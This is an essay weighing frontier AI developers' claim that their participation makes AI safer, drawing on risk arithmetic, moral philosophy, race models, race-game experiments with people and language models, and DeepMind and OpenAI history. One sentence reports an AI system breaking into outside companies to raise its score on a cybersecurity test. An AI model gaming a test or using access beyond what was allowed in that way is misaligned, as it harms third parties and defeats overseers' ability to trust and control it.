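# Evaluating AI developers' claims that their participation makes the outcome safer

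## What the claim says and what would make it true

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability available. There are only a few, and the leaders of several have warned that the technology could end in catastrophe. Some of these leaders also make the participation claim, which is that total risk from AI is lower with their company taking part than it would be without it. Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models, states this claim most openly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls the founding idea that a company that built carefully and argued for sensible rules could "reduce the overall risk from AI compared to what it would be" had it never existed.

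The claim assumes that developers can change the risk of disaster from AI. Amodei argues that they can, because the risk depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is mistaken, a careful developer's model is about as dangerous as anyone else's, and most of the case for taking part fails.

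*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, gives a more defensive version of the claim. It calls the company's position "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". This argument relies heavily on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, but frontier developers, including Anthropic, partly determine when it arrives and who builds it.

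Other developers make variants of the claim. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has long defended releasing models step by step so that society can adapt to each one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in mid-2026, after an AI system broke into outside companies while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. He said development may have to slow to leave "enough time for society to harden", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta argued in 2024 that openly released models are safer because many outsiders can inspect them. Amodei begins his case against a pause with the need to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like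 aggression to another and feed an arms race.

### How taking part could help or harm

Amodei calls his main mechanism the race to the top, in which one developer's safer practices spread to rivals through example and through competition for staff, customers and reputation. Published research is a separate benefit, since rivals can use a safety technique even if their attitude to safety hasn't changed. A developer can also influence law. Askell and colleagues say that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. OpenAI argued in a June 2026 report, covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must settle the rules. On that view, what a developer lobbies for may matter more than how it trains its models. The last mechanism is displacement, in which the developer takes a contract, market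 share or a lead that a less careful actor would otherwise have had.

Three harms weigh against these benefits. The first is acceleration, the amount by which a developer's participation brings forward dangerous capabilities. The second is the pressure that a strong new competitor puts on rivals to shorten their testing. The third is legitimacy. When people known for worrying about AI go to work at a company that builds it, outsiders may conclude that the enterprise is safer than it is. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who took a job shaping Claude's character, raises this concern about his own move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He took the job while putting the chance that such technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he wrote the post partly so that nobody would read the job as a blanket endorsement.

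The helpful and harmful effects are hard to separate because they often have the same source. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A developer that stayed behind the leaders to avoid accelerating the field would lose some of its influence over other developers.

Amodei explains that pull mainly through hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in X, and that the same thing sometimes happens with customers and the press.

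The mechanism is believable because frontier developers compete hard for a small pool of researchers. But the evidence for it is the recollection of the person with the most reason to believe it, and interest in X does not amount to adopting it. The mechanism also favours practices that candidates can see and like, so it would not help a costly internal precaution that no job applicant has heard of.

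Rivals may also have changed their behaviour because of a confounder, meaning another cause, such as government pressure. Suppose a rival begins publishing safety tests a year after Anthropic does. It may have been losing recruits to Anthropic, but a regulator or a large customer may also have asked for the tests, or one of the rival's own models may have just done something alarming. The order of events fits all of these explanations. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as whether companies that had lost no candidates to Anthropic changed just as fast.

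Even if a race to the top works as described, some developers may still act unsafely. Steven Adler (2025), in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, distinguishes creating pressure to be safer from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. He calls this gap the adoption problem and proposes minimum standards for every relevant developer to close it. He adds that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never said the race to the top is sufficient.

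### Adding up the risk

A simple piece of accounting shows what has to be true for the claim to hold. Suppose that one developer will build the decisive system, the one that settles how the arrival of powerful AI turns out. For each developer *i*, let *p* be the chance that it is the one, and *r* the chance of catastrophe if it is. Total risk is the sum over developers:

R = Σ pᵢ × rᵢ

In an invented example, developer A has a 60% chance of building the decisive system and a risk of 0.20 if it does, while developer B has a 40% chance and a risk of 0.30. A careful third developer then enters with a risk of 0.10 and gains a 30% chance, which it takes from A and B in proportion to their original chances.

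| | Without the entrant | With the entrant | With the entrant, and 0.05 more risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.120 | 0.42 × 0.20 = 0.084 | 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.105 |
| B | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.120 | 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.084 | 0.28 × 0.35 = 0.098 |
| Entrant | none | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| Total | 0.240 | 0.198 | 0.248 |

Displacement alone cuts the total risk from 0.240 to 0.198. If the extra competition makes every developer hurry, and hurrying adds 0.05 to each one's risk, the total rises to 0.248, slightly worse than without the entrant. The entrant lowers the total only if hurrying adds less to each developer's risk than the entrant's share times the difference between the previous average risk and its own: 0.30 × (0.24 − 0.10) = 0.042.

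The last column also shows why being safer than one's rivals does not establish a net benefit. The entrant in that column is the safest of the three, at 0.15 against 0.25 and 0.35. Critics could accept every favourable comparison between its practices and its rivals' and still be right that it made things worse.

Small changes in the assumptions can change the result considerably. If the entrant takes its whole share from A, the more careful incumbent, displacement lowers the total only to 0.21, compared with 0.18 if it takes the whole share from B. A company that recruits and sells on its reputation for care might well draw more from A. The race to the top enters the sum as a cut in the rivals' risk. In the bad case, where the total is 0.248, cutting A's and B's risk by just over 0.011 each would bring it back to 0.240. Whether rivals changed their practices, and why, can therefore determine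 whether the entrant raises or lowers the total risk. The 0.05 is an assumption; formal models of races are attempts to derive such a figure from the competitors' incentives.

The accounting starts from a questionable assumption, that a single system will be decisive. If every developer instead ends up with a dangerous system, and each can fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (0.80 × 0.70) = 0.44 without the entrant and 1 − (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.496 with it. The entrant displaces nobody in this case, so even a very careful one adds risk, which it has to offset by making the others safer or limiting the damage they do. Amodei has a possible reply, because he expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against those that others build carelessly or misuse.

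### Compared with what?

Describing what would have happened "without the entrant" requires choosing among several counterfactuals, such as one where the developer never existed or one where it didn't take a given action.

The simplest baseline removes the company along with its people and money, which would in fact have gone elsewhere. Carlsmith judges Anthropic a net good in expectation, partly because the AI landscape feels worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure of this judgment than he would like to be. He adds in a footnote that anyone imagining that world has to imagine what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. Suppose the entrant's staff in the example would otherwise have joined A and lowered its risk from 0.20 to 0.15. The overall risk without the entrant would then be 0.21 instead of 0.24. The entrant's best case, 0.198, is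 only 0.012 lower, and very little acceleration would cancel that gain. But the staff might equally have achieved nothing at A, if its managers ignored them.

The company can also be compared with a slower version of itself. If the entrant stayed behind the frontier, had only a 10% chance of building the decisive system, and added 0.01 to everyone's risk, the total risk would be 0.236. If it raced ahead for a 30% chance and added 0.04, the total would be 0.238. Both totals are lower than the total with no company at all, and the slower company's is marginally lower. So even if a developer is right that its existence makes the world safer, it could be wrong to use this to defend its pace. Judging whether the founders were right to start the company requires the comparison with no company, while a board or legislature deciding what it should do next year needs the comparison with a slower one.

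None of the comparisons addresses whether the lower total is low enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a halt, write on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the less reckless companies are "very visibly not on top of the challenges" (under the heading *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*). Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, nearly agrees. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may build it anyway.

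### Judging a developer from outside

No outsider can measure the entrant's own risk of 0.10, the most favourable number in the example. People infer it from what a developer says and does, and statements are easy to make. Alex Bores, a New York State assemblymember, complained that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

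A costly signal is better evidence. It reveals a developer's priorities because a developer with other priorities would not pay for it. Expense alone does not make an action a costly signal. In June 2026 Amodei published policy proposals, promised them "substantial financial backing", and described them as first steps "to signal our seriousness". The money is a real cost, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected fresh accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules in order to lock in its dominance, and a company with that motive would have spent the same money. The signal is more informative if the rules would bind Anthropic at least as tightly as its rivals.

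Some people discount even statements that look plainly bad for business. A commenter on Carlsmith's post wrote that outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and that many people take warnings of human extinction for marketing. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Each of those decisions needs checking against the same definition.

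### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers were arguing about the displacement part of the claim fifty years ago. In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams criticizes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. He imagines George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, but George objects to such weapons. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will push the work along faster.

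A utilitarian thinks George should obviously take the job, but Williams disputes that this is obvious. He argues that utilitarianism leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do, and he connects that idea with integrity. If he is right, a developer that proved beyond doubt that its participation makes the outcome safer would still have to justify building the dangerous technology itself, because a safer outcome does not automatically make that permissible.

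Williams doesn't help us judge whether the total really is lower, because he stipulates that it is. The laboratory already exists, the post will be filled, and everyone knows how keen the rival is. In the terms of the example above, displacement is complete and acceleration is zero. A new AI company, by contrast, adds a laboratory to the field. Williams also sets aside how George's choice might influence others, reasoning that George's situation is not public enough for this to arise. But rivals, investors and governments all watch a frontier developer, and the race to the top depends on their watching.

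Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse "it makes no difference whether or not I do it" in a 1975 essay (Polish translation *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). His main example is again a scientist considering weapons research, and he thinks the best reply is to point to side effects. A scientist who refuses might do something more useful instead. Refusing on principle can also shift the profession's moral climate a little, while accepting lends the work respectability, and a weapons researcher who campaigns against weapons research looks like a hypocrite. These effects are larger for prominent people; Glover remarks that it would matter what someone like Bertrand Russell did. There can also be what he calls spirals, in which the number of people already doing something leads more to join them. He allows, though, that side effects will sometimes favour taking the job.

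Another of Glover's arguments applies to acceleration. A hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each eats one villager's dinner. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it. By that reasoning, if several developers each bring dangerous capabilities forward by a few weeks, they cannot all count their own contribution to the harm as zero.

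Glover is less impressed by the question "what if everyone did that?". The full description of the act is taking the job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and if everyone did that, the result would be much the same. Applying the test without considering other people's behaviour can lead to disastrous conclusions, such as that one country should disarm while its enemies stay armed. Carlsmith reasons similarly about a developer stopping alone. Some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so following the policy one wishes everybody would follow does not make them follow it too. Carlsmith does support coordinated restraint, which would change what the others do. Glover also does not accept that avoiding personal wrongdoing settles the matter if other people suffer as a result.

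Later work asked how large the difference between a person and their replacement usually is. William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, argues that the harm one does in a controversial job should be set against the harm a replacement would have done. His main example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the proceeds to save 1,200 Jews. The example is good support for the view that working inside a bad system can be permissible. It is a poor model for an AI company, because Schindler helped by doing his job badly, while Amodei's theory works best for a company that is very good at its job. MacAskill also takes seriously the worry that colleagues will corrupt the idealist, and suggests public pledges or a legally binding deed as protection.

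A reply from the Oxford Uehiro Centre warns that people feel wholly responsible for the good they do and only partly responsible for harm they share in. It cites a Wall Street veteran's estimate that, to undo the damage, everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give more to charity than they had ever made.

Replacement is also more complicated than one person taking another's place. Benjamin Todd's *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) points out that whoever takes the job I decline leaves another job open, which somebody else then fills, and so on. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that had made replaceability one of its early ideas. In its article *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), he apologised for having presented the idea too simply, at times as a partial defence of harmful work. Sometimes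 nobody suitable takes the post. The person hired is often much better at the job than the runner-up, which in a harmful job may mean more harm. And if a replacement would have done half the damage anyway, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm".

Todd advises making anyone who uses this argument fill in the details. A frontier developer would have to say which rivals would have held its share of the field if it had stayed out, where its researchers and its investors' money would have gone, and how much later the dangerous capabilities would have arrived.

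## What race models predict when a careful developer enters

How much a new competitor speeds up a race depends on how its rivals respond. Game theorists study these responses with race models, in which each competitor does whatever serves it best given what the others are doing. Much of the work on AI races follows Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

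### How much safety the leader can afford

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

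A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. In the full-information version, every team knows every other team's capability.

Suppose the leader's capability is Δ higher than the runner-up's, and the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up has two options:

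1. It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the runner-up values that outcome at 1 − e, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
2. It can undercut the leader. To make up the gap it has to drop its own safety below s − Δ. It then wins, with an expected payoff just under s − Δ.

Letting the leader win is at least as good when (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates.

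If the leader's capability is 3.0, the runner-up's is 2.4 and e is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The runner-up could win only with a safety level below 0.15, so winning would be worth less than 0.15 to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.75 = 0.15, so the runner-up gains nothing by lowering its safety to win.

Now a third team enters. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, and mention differing enmities only as a possible refinement. This section extends their model by letting e differ between teams. Each rival then caps the leader's safety at that rival's distance behind the leader divided by its own e, and the lowest cap determines the outcome.

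| Who enters | Ceiling set by the closest threat | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.6/0.8, from the runner-up at 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Entrant at 2.8, e = 0.8 | 0.2/0.8, from the entrant | 0.25 |
| Entrant at 2.8, e = 0.2 | 0.6/0.8, from the runner-up at 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Entrant at 3.2, any e | 0.2/0.8, from the old leader | 0.25 |
| Entrant at 3.6, any e | 0.6/0.8, from the old leader | 0.75 |

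In the model, the risk of disaster triples, from 25% to 75%, when an entrant wants to win as much as everyone else, even though the entrant does not win. An entrant with the same capability that is content for others to win leaves the risk at 25%, because the leader behaves exactly as before. Any benefit from its presence must come from something the model leaves out.

The rows where the entrant takes the lead are the hardest to reconcile with the participation claim. The old leader is now the threat, and the formula no longer includes the entrant's own e. With a lead of 0.2, the entrant can maintain a safety of only 0.25, however much its staff care about avoiding disaster. It has to reach 3.6 to get back to 0.75. The earlier sum of risks assumed that the entrant's risk would be low regardless of the race, but here the race determines how careful a winner can be.

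A binding commitment would change this. Suppose the entrant at 3.2 could bind itself to complete safety whatever the others did. It would score 2.2 and lose, and the old leader would win with a safety of 0.75. An entrant with a low e would much prefer that to winning with a safety of 0.25.

In this model, the harm depends on how badly the entrant needs to win and how close the race becomes. The parameter e measures how much a developer dislikes a rival's *safe* victory. Amodei has remarked that the race to the top works better for a leading company. That is a reason to want to lead, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic's e is close to zero. Fear that rivals are careless does not by itself raise e, but fear of who would control the technology, such as Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, does.

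Outsiders can't see a company's e, but companies can change what winning and losing are worth to them. Bova and colleagues analyse a pledge by developers to give away a large share of enormous profits from AI. Suppose every team in the example pledges half the prize to good causes and values donated money at 80% of money it keeps. By their formula, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the leader's safety with the entrant at 2.8 rises from 0.25 to 0.45. If only the entrant signed, safety would rise only to 0.26, because losing would be as unattractive to the entrant as before.

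### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With a maximum of 4 and e = 0.8, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
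|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 7% | 19% |
| 3 | 0% | 7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0% | 21% | 39% |

More teams mean more risk under full information because the top two tend to be closer in capability. Their average gap shrinks from 1.33 with two teams to 0.67 with five. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams reduce the risk. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. All these figures assume that the newcomer is an ordinary competitor with the same enmity as the rest, so they don't measure the effect of adding a careful developer.

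Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is more dangerous when developers know everyone's capabilities, because a developer in close second place learns that it could win. If that held for real developers, a company that published its models' capabilities for transparency could increase the danger.

Later models mostly reach the opposite conclusion. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, summarise a study that found that revealing capabilities lowers risk, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar view using a model in which competitors react to each other over time. Two profit-seeking firms continually choose how fast to advance, while a safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a steady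 rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and keeping a safe pace are both stable. A safe pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can tempt them to race without helping them enforce restraint.

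This also weakens the earlier conclusion about close races. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, firms that are level at the safety threshold keep pace with it together, and a firm that gets too far ahead of the threshold pauses. A careful entrant might help by convincing its rival that the danger is real, or by shifting a race from one stable pattern to the other. This is an extrapolation, because the model has only two firms and neither is unusually careful.

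### People and language models in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more for that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with their share of Unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

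From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the others. Neither preregistered prediction held up. Behaviour did not differ between the 60% and 90% groups, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a separate gamble, did not predict how they raced.

The finding in the title comes from analyses the researchers devised after seeing these results. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when players' first moves are left out. It also changes sign after a player's own Unsafe move. The response to the rival's last move is much more robust. In the same analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if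 the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

Because of that response, an entrant might make its rivals more cautious if it stayed careful, but less cautious if it cut corners to catch up. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because every race had two players and nobody entered partway through. The penalty also fell only on the winner, whereas the disaster AI developers worry about would hurt everyone.

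Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People played Unsafe 56% of the time.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of an extra competitor. In these races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

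These results are weak evidence about AI companies. Among the models tested this way, telling a model to act as a cautious or a daring executive changed its Unsafe rate by 51 to 98 percentage points. A small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could recite the rules with 97% accuracy but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Claude's relative caution in the game is no evidence about how cautious its developer is.

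### What the basic model leaves out

In the 2013 model, teams never copy each other's precautions, no government sets a minimum standard, and a given increase in safety always slows a team by the same amount. Changing any one of these assumptions can undo the drop in the worked example, where an entrant at 2.8 cut the leader's safety from 0.75 to 0.25.

In evolutionary race models, developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best response. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulate up to about a thousand developers, each of which always takes precautions or never does. From time to time, one developer compares its payoff with a competitor's, and the developer is more likely to switch to the competitor's approach the better the competitor is doing. In a short race where skipping precautions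 makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, when the chance of disaster from unsafe development is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.

The researchers then make some developers permanently safe, starting with those that compete with the most others. In short races, a small minority of these well-connected developers leads many of the others to act safely. In very long races, one such developer, 0.1% of the population, is usually enough. This is the closest the modelling literature comes to a race to the top, and it shows that a safe developer can do good even if no rival cares about safety for its own sake.

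The result relies on a few developers having far more connections than the others. When every developer competes with every other, the trap is as bad as before, and the handful of frontier developers seem closer to this case. The benefit of uneven connections also largely disappears if a developer's payoff is averaged over its competitors rather than summed. The permanently safe developers in the model also stay safe even when they are losing, which would be hard for a company with investors.

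Suppose instead that the law forbids any team in the worked example from going below a safety of 0.55. The entrant at 2.8 could beat a leader at 0.75 only by going below that minimum, so the leader can return to 0.75 without being undercut. The law therefore protects a higher level of safety than it requires. An entrant that made such a law more likely could undo the harm of its own arrival, provided that the law bound every serious competitor, including those abroad.

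In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. They find that commitment devices, limits on resources and the entry of a cautious public developer can each improve outcomes in some circumstances. The result for public entry does not necessarily apply to a private company, which has to earn a return. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. This finding applies more closely to a new company that hires researchers away from existing ones than to one that brings new people into the field.

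Research can help by reducing how much speed a developer gives up for safety. If each unit of safety takes away k units of speed instead of one, the derivation above gives a safety of Δ/(k × e). Halving k from 1 would raise the leader's safety in the example from 0.25 to 0.5, and cutting it by two-thirds would bring safety back to 0.75. The entrant deserves credit only for the research that nobody else would have done by then.

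Jensen and colleagues model the "safety tax", the performance a developer gives up to make its system safe. In their model, developers keep safety high even in a close race when the tax is low. But entry intensifies the race, which can slow the safety research that could lower the tax. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have less time to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones arrive. Fierce competition also draws people and computing power away from safety work.

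Jensen and colleagues' model is also relevant to how careful an entrant has to be. They ask what happens when one of two developers gets cheaper computing power, where the more careful developer is the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the careful developer is better than helping the rival. If the careful developer is only somewhat more careful, helping it often makes the outcome less safe, because the rival puts less effort into safety to keep up and the careful developer can't compensate. They say a developer that cared only about safety would be an exception. They solved the model numerically for a range of assumptions rather than proving the result in general, and the number of developers is fixed, so helping a careful developer only approximates its entry.

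## DeepMind and OpenAI: earlier developers founded on safety grounds

Real companies' attitudes to safety change over time, although the race models treat them as fixed. DeepMind and OpenAI have existed long enough to show how this happens. Both had founders who worried about AI risk years before Anthropic existed, and who set up safeguards to keep the work careful once it became valuable.

### DeepMind

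Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer the next year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The founders never published a participation claim as explicit as Anthropic's, so the best evidence of their reasoning is what they asked of Google, which bought the company in 2014. Google agreed to set up an AI ethics board, but neither company would say who sat on it.

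The founders then spent years seeking more independence. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that they wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021) explains in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that granting independence made no financial sense for Google, which had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The founders no longer had the bargaining power they held before the sale and could only ask Google to agree.

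In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*). By then Google controlled every formal safeguard the founders had sought, but Hassabis led the combined laboratory after the merger. If the aim was to have someone who takes the risk seriously in a job that a less careful person would otherwise have held, DeepMind may have achieved it, although Hassabis has no structure that would let him refuse his employer.

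### The case for founding OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

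Altman's argument, like Anthropic's, moves from the claim that AI will be built anyway to the claim that a new developer would take the place of a worse one. It doesn't address how Google would respond to a new rival. Musk worried mainly about control. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the 2013 race model, that attitude counts as high enmity, which makes a new entrant more dangerous.

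Altman proposed several safeguards in 2015. A foundation would own the technology, and the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. He also said the organisation would "aggressively support all regulation".

Competition affected OpenAI from its first day. On the morning of the launch, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his new staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, wrote that "the business of building safe AGI" required the best AI results every year and a rapid increase from 600 to 5,000 specialised chips.

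Another co-founder, Greg Brockman, set out the most complete early version of the participation claim in January 2018. He told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it OpenAI had to try to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, and keep other developers honest by "leading by example". He also said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. About an hour later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, sent Musk a less hopeful view. He wrote that a laboratory that could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale.

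### What became of OpenAI's safeguards

Later in 2018 OpenAI published a Charter containing what people now call the assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

A developer that reliably did this would put little pressure on a careful leader, as the race model implies it should. But the clause leaves OpenAI to decide whether a rival is careful, shares its values and is close enough to qualify. People who founded a company because they distrusted its rivals are unlikely to decide that one qualifies. The clause also doesn't apply when the leader is careless or when two developers are level. In the same document, OpenAI committed to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities",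 on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough.

The nonprofit could not raise the billions of dollars that its leaders thought they needed for computing. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a timeline written during the litigation, dates this realisation to early 2017. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) cited both the cap and the assist clause as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap was supposed to remove the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for unlimited profit. A cap of 100 times still leaves plenty of temptation, and the 2025 restructuring replaced it with ordinary shares.

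The board's power over the chief executive failed more visibly. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The episode showed that the directors could not enforce a decision that staff and investors opposed. It was not a clean test of whether they could intervene on safety grounds, since Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, said that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety.

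OpenAI then tried to become a more conventional company. Musk sued, and former employees and nonprofit leaders asked regulators to intervene, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) recounts. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to remove the nonprofit's control. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit holds roughly a quarter of the shares and can still block major decisions and fire executives, according to *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion when the company filed to go public in June 2026.

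Critics have emphasized a smaller change, the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement, which Gioino (2026) notes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traces the deletion to the 2024 version, which commits OpenAI only to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The deletion is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had already described its mission in nearly the same words in its 2018 Charter.

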